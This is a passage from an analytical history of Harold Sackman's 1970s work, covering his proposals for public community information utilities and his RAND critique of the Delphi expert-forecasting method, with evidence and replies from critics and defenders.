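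Sackman's first book on the subject was *The Information Utility and Social Choice* (1970). He edited it with Norman Nie, a political scientist and one of the creators of SPSS, a widely used statistics program. The book went beyond Sackman's general philosophy to discuss particular institutions. It had chapters on regulation and public data banks, and a whole part on political participation. Its contributors wrote about elected representatives, interest groups and the problems of polling people through the utility.

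In his contribution to the volume, quoted in *Informational Public Utility?* (Hauben, 1998), Sackman complained that manufacturers had no guidance about what the public wanted or needed. He warned that if planners pursued only immediate profit, the utility could become "the most barren wasteland of them all". He hoped instead for utilities around the world that would spread scientific knowledge and methods through international cooperation. J. C. R. Licklider, who had backed SDC's time-sharing work, gave the keynote address at the conference on which the book was based. According to Hauben's summary, Licklider thought that as the network developed, people could use it to communicate with one another or could passively receive whatever it sent them.

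In 1971 Sackman wrote *Mass information and social excellence*, a 284-page book on the subject. He then edited *Computers and the Problems of Society* (1972) with Harold Borko, an information scientist who had also worked at SDC. At the conference with Nie, Borko had urged scientists to take responsibility for how people used their work. Separate chapters of the 1972 book covered particular social problems, and Sackman's introduction attacked the people he held responsible for the poor state of public computing.

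In that introduction, Sackman estimated public spending on computer technology at $100 billion in one generation, and saw little humane use of computers for everyone in return. He accused vendors of a "gentleman's agreement" to hold down software costs by leaving out testing, evaluation and training for users. He also accused university computer scientists of gaining respectability through esoteric work while ignoring people and social problems.

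The charge against vendors plausibly describes what customers got, but this could have happened without any agreement among the vendors. If buyers compared machines by price and speed, each vendor had its own reason to skimp on training. The charge against universities is too sweeping. Three of the five experiments on computer users that Sackman had reviewed in 1968 came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Stanford.

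In *Computers and Social Choice* (1972), Sackman called on the computing profession to work toward certifying its members, protecting users and regulating computer services as public utilities. He expected computer services to produce a new kind of individualism, and he wanted society, rather than the marketplace, to shape it. He also wanted introductory courses at every level of school to prepare people for the coming utilities.

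Certification fits awkwardly with Sackman's earlier work. The written test in the SDC experiments had failed to predict how well experienced programmers would perform, so a similar exam might have kept out good programmers and let in bad ones. Certification would also have given the profession more control over who could run computer systems, though Sackman's main fear was control by a technical elite. Regulation and safeguards for users address that fear more directly.

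### Easy systems and the community prototype

A public utility would be of little use if ordinary people couldn't work it. In *Some Exploratory Experience with Easy Computer Systems*, Sackman (1973) looked at six systems meant to be easy to use, from interactive graphics to simple information retrieval. Their users included executives, scientists, students and residents of ghettos. Some systems failed because of what Sackman called culture shock, or because their promoters had promised too much. Others succeeded because they helped people solve problems at work faster and better, or because enthusiasts in the community won people over.

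He concluded that there were "no easy conclusions for easy systems". Six such different cases could not show which cause mattered most, but they suggest that a system's success depended partly on the people around it, which supports his complaint about the lack of training. His experiments had also found very large differences between users, so equal access to a terminal would not have given everyone equal use of it.

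The most detailed plan for a utility came from a conference whose papers were published in a 501-page book, *Planning community information utilities* (Sackman and Boehm, 1972). Sackman's co-editor, Barry Boehm, was a computer scientist at RAND who later became known for his methods of estimating the cost of software. The book first presents the general case for a utility, then describes the services, technology and organisation of a prototype for one community.

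Parker, Boehm and Sackman (1972), in *Community Information Utilities*, reported that the participants agreed that the service should be a true public utility, that everyone had a right to public information, and that anyone who wanted a terminal should get one free. They also wanted to test the service in one community before extending it. But they disagreed about who should own the utility, who should manage the public files, and whether all terminals should be alike. By Sackman's own account of information power, ownership and control of the files were the most important questions. A free terminal lets a citizen look things up, but it gives her no say over what the files contain or who else may use them.

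The engineering was uncertain too. In *Software for the Community Information Utility*, Cohen (1972) asked how a system would schedule its work under heavy loads and how large its data bank would have to be, and recommended simulations and pilot projects to find out. Paul Baran, an engineer who had worked out an early form of packet switching at RAND, contributed a 44-page chapter, *Computer-Communications for the Community Information Utility*. In *Education and Library Services for Community Information Utilities*, Farquhar (1972) described a home connected to television programmes, a computer and the library. He expected children and young adults to spend more time at home as a result, and thought some might become isolated.

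*Arguments for a moratorium on the construction of a community information utility*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, called for caution and a decentralized approach. In May 1975, the journal's *acm forum* printed six pages of letters on community information utilities from McCarthy, Anderson and colleagues (1975). Decentralization would have changed Sackman's problem considerably. If many companies offered services over ordinary telephone lines, no single organisation would hold all the information power, but the public would have to regulate many companies instead of one.

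A much smaller public system was already running by then. In August 1973 members of ONE, an urban commune in San Francisco, put a terminal in a Berkeley record shop and connected it by telephone to a second-hand mainframe. According to Logic, anyone could walk in and add or search for notices, and people used the system to arrange carpools, advertise concerts and publish poems. ONE saw the project as political and offered it as a public service. In the second half of the decade cheap microprocessors let people own computers, and interest in a shared public utility faded. *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again* (2017), a history of the term "computer utility", questions whether a true one has ever existed.

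## His critique of the Delphi forecasting method

Sackman had called for controlled experiments at SDC, and at RAND he applied the same demand to Delphi, the institute's own method of polling anonymous experts. RAND researchers had developed it for the Air Force around 1950. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975), a collection of papers on the method, reports that experts in the first study were asked to think like a Soviet planner, choose American industrial targets, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount.

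Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer made Delphi widely known with a 1964 RAND study that forecast developments in science, population control, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. Helmer and the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already argued for the method's underlying idea that because the social sciences have few exact laws to predict from, planners have to draw on what experts know but cannot fully spell out. Linstone and Turoff thought more than a thousand Delphi studies might have been done by 1974.

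### How a Delphi study runs

A director picks a panel of experts and sends them the same questionnaire. The director works out the median answer to each question and the quartiles, which mark off the highest and lowest quarters of the answers. The panel sees these figures and answers again. Panelists whose answers lie outside the quartiles may have to give reasons, which the director passes on without names. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

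In an invented example set in 1970, a director asks seven experts when half of American homes will have a computer terminal. With seven answers, the lower and upper quartiles are the second-earliest and second-latest dates.

| Round | Estimates (invented) | Median | Quartiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1978, 1980, 1983, 1985, 1990, 2000, 2020 | 1985 | 1980–2000 |
| 2 | 1980, 1983, 1984, 1986, 1990, 1995, 2010 | 1986 | 1983–1995 |
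| 3 | 1982, 1984, 1985, 1986, 1988, 1991, 2005 | 1986 | 1984–1991 |

After the first round, the expert who said 1978 explains that the telephone lines are already there, and the one who said 2020 doubts that families will pay. By the third round the median has settled, and the director reports 1986, with a range of 1984 to 1991. The range has shrunk from 20 years to seven, and it no longer shows that one expert still says 2005. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that a wide first-round spread narrowed in this way in most of RAND's own experiments.

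### Why RAND assessed its own method

Barry Boehm, who had edited the book on community information utilities with Sackman, prompted the assessment because he thought it was long overdue. The Air Force paid for it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) thanked colleagues for two lively "adversary" seminars and for detailed reviews of his draft. One colleague's criticism led him to overhaul and expand the draft, and another insisted on a more balanced treatment.

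Sackman examined about 150 of several hundred Delphi studies. He judged the method mainly against the standards for psychological tests that the American Psychological Association and two educational bodies had published in 1966. These require the makers of a test to describe the people they tried it on and to show that it gives stable results and measures what they say it measures. He expected Delphi's supporters to object that it was not a test, and answered that anyone who draws conclusions from a questionnaire faces the same problems of sampling and reliability.

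Delphi did badly by these standards. Directors rarely reported margins of error or tested their questions beforehand, and Sackman found no study that anyone had repeated later with a new panel to see whether the forecasts were stable.

In one case Sackman overstated the uncertainty of Delphi forecasts. Two panels had separately forecast the same 55 events, and for events expected before 1990 the differences between their median dates had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. The forecaster Joseph Martino considered this highly consistent. Sackman replied that the true median could lie up to seven years either side of the forecast, a band of 14 years. But a difference between two panels includes the errors of both. If the panels were equally reliable, each one's error would be 3.54 divided by √2, or 2.5 years, and the band would be about ten years wide. That is still imprecise for events expected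 within 20 years, so his criticism holds.

### Experts, laymen and the choice of a panel

Sackman collected evidence that experts often forecast no differently from laymen. Two studies from 1938, with more than 600 subjects between them, had found that expertise made little difference to predictions of social events. Michael Bedford of Bell Canada gave 26 experts and 25 housewives the same questionnaire on future communication services in the home and found few differences. Sackman's own students ranked the forecasts from the 1964 RAND study by expected date. Their rankings typically correlated at about .70 with the experts', where 1 would mean the same order. He admitted that this was an informal classroom exercise and that the students had six more years of events to draw on.

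Some of Sackman's own evidence suggests that expertise does improve forecasts. In a 1966 test of economic forecasting, the more experienced participants were more accurate in 20 comparisons and less accurate in 10, with two ties. Sackman called such results marginal, since a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. But a small study that narrowly misses statistical significance is not evidence that experience makes no difference. He also described experts' forecasts of national income as effectively the same as a simple projection of the previous year's growth, although the experts' average error of $10 billion was a sixth smaller than the projection's $12 billion.

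OBrien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, reviewed much of the same research and added more. Gordon Welty had repeated a Delphi study on how technology would change American values, replacing the original 58 experts with 192 engineering students and later with 43 sociology students. Neither group differed significantly from the experts. OBrien found one exception among such comparisons, an experiment where expert health planners produced considerably better plans than consumers did. Most of the studies that found no difference dealt with values, family life or services in the home, which everyone knows something about. Sackman's charge is therefore well supported for social questions, but the evidence is much thinner for specialised technical ones.

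He also objected to how directors chose their experts. They tended to invite people they knew, and he found no study that listed each panellist's relevant training and experience. RAND was aware of this difficulty, since Brown (1968) had called the selection of experts an intricate problem in *Delphi Process*. Sackman's worst example, which a colleague had found in *The New Yorker*, was a Delphi study for the US government on how much asbestos dust to allow in workplaces. Only one member of its health panel had never taken money from the asbestos industry for consulting or research. That member, Dr. Selikoff, asked why anyone was guessing when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown the effects.

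In reply to this sort of criticism, Linstone and Turoff said that every committee or study group has to choose its members, so the problem is not unique to Delphi. They were right that an ordinary committee of the same people would have been just as biased. But a Delphi report turns the panelists' views into a median and a range, which makes it harder for a reader to see who argued for what.

Dropouts make the sample even less certain. Bedford found that those who left his study had been more critical of it than those who stayed. If critics leave, a panel can move toward agreement without anyone changing their mind. O'Brien cites one study that lost about 80% of its participants and two with questionnaire return rates of only about 30%.

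### Vague questions and pressure to agree

Sackman thought many Delphi questions were too vague to have a right answer. He imagined asking when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. Someone thinking of printed books could answer the sixteenth century, someone thinking of television the 1950s, and someone thinking of interactive computers in every industrial country the next century. He compared such questions to inkblot tests, in which people's answers reveal more about themselves than about the inkblot.

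People also answered quickly. Sackman timed himself as a panellist in a Bell Canada study and took 65 minutes to answer 207 questions, about 19 seconds each. He deliberately went as fast as he could, so other panellists may have taken more care, but according to the instructions an hour should have been enough.

Sackman drew on social psychology to explain the agreement that followed. In Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, people in a dark room watched a fixed point of light, which seems to drift when there is nothing to compare it with. They gave widely different estimates of how far it moved when they were alone, but soon converged once they heard one another's estimates, although the light had not moved. Sackman argued that a Delphi panel converges for the same reason, because the median looks like the correct answer and only dissenters have to justify themselves.

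He also used an experiment by Douglas McGregor on guesses about the size of the American Communist Party. With no information, the middle half of the guesses ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. After McGregor gave the same people membership figures five times too high, the middle half ran from 160,000 to 180,000, when the true figure was about 35,000. This shows how easily people follow false information, but a Delphi director normally feeds back opinions rather than facts. OBrien cites three more relevant studies in which researchers gave panellists invented first-round results and the average answer moved toward those results. One of these studies appeared in Linstone and Turoff's own book.

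Moving toward the group is not always a mistake, because the expert in the invented example who said 2020 may have learned something from the others, whereas Sherif's subjects had nothing to learn. The narrower range alone cannot show whether experts learned or merely conformed. Linstone and Turoff accepted part of the criticism, warning that if a director ignores disagreements, discouraged dissenters drop out and leave an artificial consensus. John Ludlow, who ran Delphi studies on regional planning in Michigan and wrote a chapter for their book, thought the method could be a powerful tool for manipulating opinion and policy.

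Delphi's developers kept answers anonymous so that a forceful or senior person could not dominate and people could change their minds without embarrassment. Sackman thought anonymity left nobody responsible, because the director was only reporting what the experts had said, the experts could blame one another, and the customer had followed the best advice available. O'Brien found that in 13 of 19 experiments people answered signed and unsigned questionnaires alike. This suggests that anonymity changes answers less than either side assumed. However, the experiments tested people filling in forms, not juniors facing their superiors across a table. A director can meet much of Sackman's objection by publishing the panellists' names and qualifications while keeping their individual answers private.

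### Checking forecasts against outcomes

Sackman complained that hardly anyone had checked whether Delphi forecasts came true. Dalkey had tested the method on facts from almanacs, such as the population of a city, but success at those is weak evidence that it can predict events decades away. Martino was comparing older forecasts with outcomes by asking people whether the events had happened, which Sackman dismissed as checking opinion with opinion. In one clear test, a study of the 1952 presidential election, seven panellists converged after four rounds on a win for Adlai Stevenson, who lost.

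Sackman was less careful with another test. He wrote that face-to-face groups had done substantially better than Delphi at estimating the work needed for a piece of software. O'Brien reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

Some later evidence supports Sackman. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that researchers went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast and found that the forecasts had been too optimistic and many contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This is only one study, though, and it relied partly on the contributors' own judgment of how they had done.

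Experiments on accuracy have been more favorable to Delphi. Rowe and Wright's review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), found that Delphi did better than simply combining separate individual answers in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. It did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. If feedback only made people conform, the later rounds should not have outperformed simple pooling so often. But Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, and they warned that laboratory versions differ in important ways from the original, as they had with Bolger in *Delphi* (1991). The review is therefore evidence against Sackman's claim that the consensus is worthless, but it does not show that a panel can forecast events 20 years ahead.

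### The recommendation and the replies

Sackman considered recommending higher standards for Delphi, but decided its assumptions were too unscientific to repair. He recommended that institutions, companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi until experiments had established its principles. He wanted social scientists trained in psychological measurement to design proper questionnaires instead. He did not object to Delphi as an informal way of exploring a problem, and he still hoped that polls would sample attitudes to the future from the whole population instead of small groups of experts.

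Sackman conceded that he had not surveyed all applications of Delphi, and that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". He wanted people to replace Delphi with "demonstrably superior" techniques, but he had not systematically compared it with other forecasting methods. A careful questionnaire would measure people's expectations more accurately, but Sackman offered no evidence that it would predict events better.

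Lexington Books published the critique as a book, *Delphi critique*, in 1975. That year the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses, including replies from Joseph Coates and Peter Goldschmidt. According to OBrien, Helmer called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, though he admitted that many other criticisms of Delphi were justified. Brian Twiss thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be ignored, partly because RAND had published them. Sackman answered in 1976 that there was still almost no critical scientific literature on Delphi.

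Linstone and Turoff described Delphi as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem, and called it "more of an art than a science". On that description, a test manual is the wrong standard for judging much of what Delphi does. But a director who takes this view can hardly present the median as a scientific forecast, the practice Sackman most objected to.

The test standards fit some parts of Delphi better than others. A director can try out the wording of questions, explain how he chose the panel, count the dropouts and publish the full spread of answers, whether or not anyone has data on the subject. But he cannot show in advance that a forecast for 1990 is correct. The standards allow for this by requiring a publisher who recommends a test for long-term prediction without long-term evidence to state that its validity is undetermined. Sackman quoted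 that rule, but his recommendation went further than the standards, which call for a warning in such cases rather than a ban.

The case for Delphi also depends on the alternative. Linstone and Turoff pointed out that the Air Force could have studied the bombing question with computer models, but these would have been almost too large for the machines of the early 1950s and would still have depended on guesses about Soviet policy. A planner in that position needs the least bad way of combining guesses. The asbestos panel did not have that excuse, because the deaths had already provided evidence.

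RAND researchers kept using the method. Khodyakov (2023), who works there, describes Delphi as a substitute for empirical evidence where none exists, and says its purpose is to explore whether a diverse group of handpicked experts agrees. The purpose of the original RAND study was to obtain the most reliable consensus possible. Under Khodyakov's aim, the director of a Delphi study can report continuing disagreement as a finding, which removes one reason to press participants to conform, but must still justify the choice of experts.
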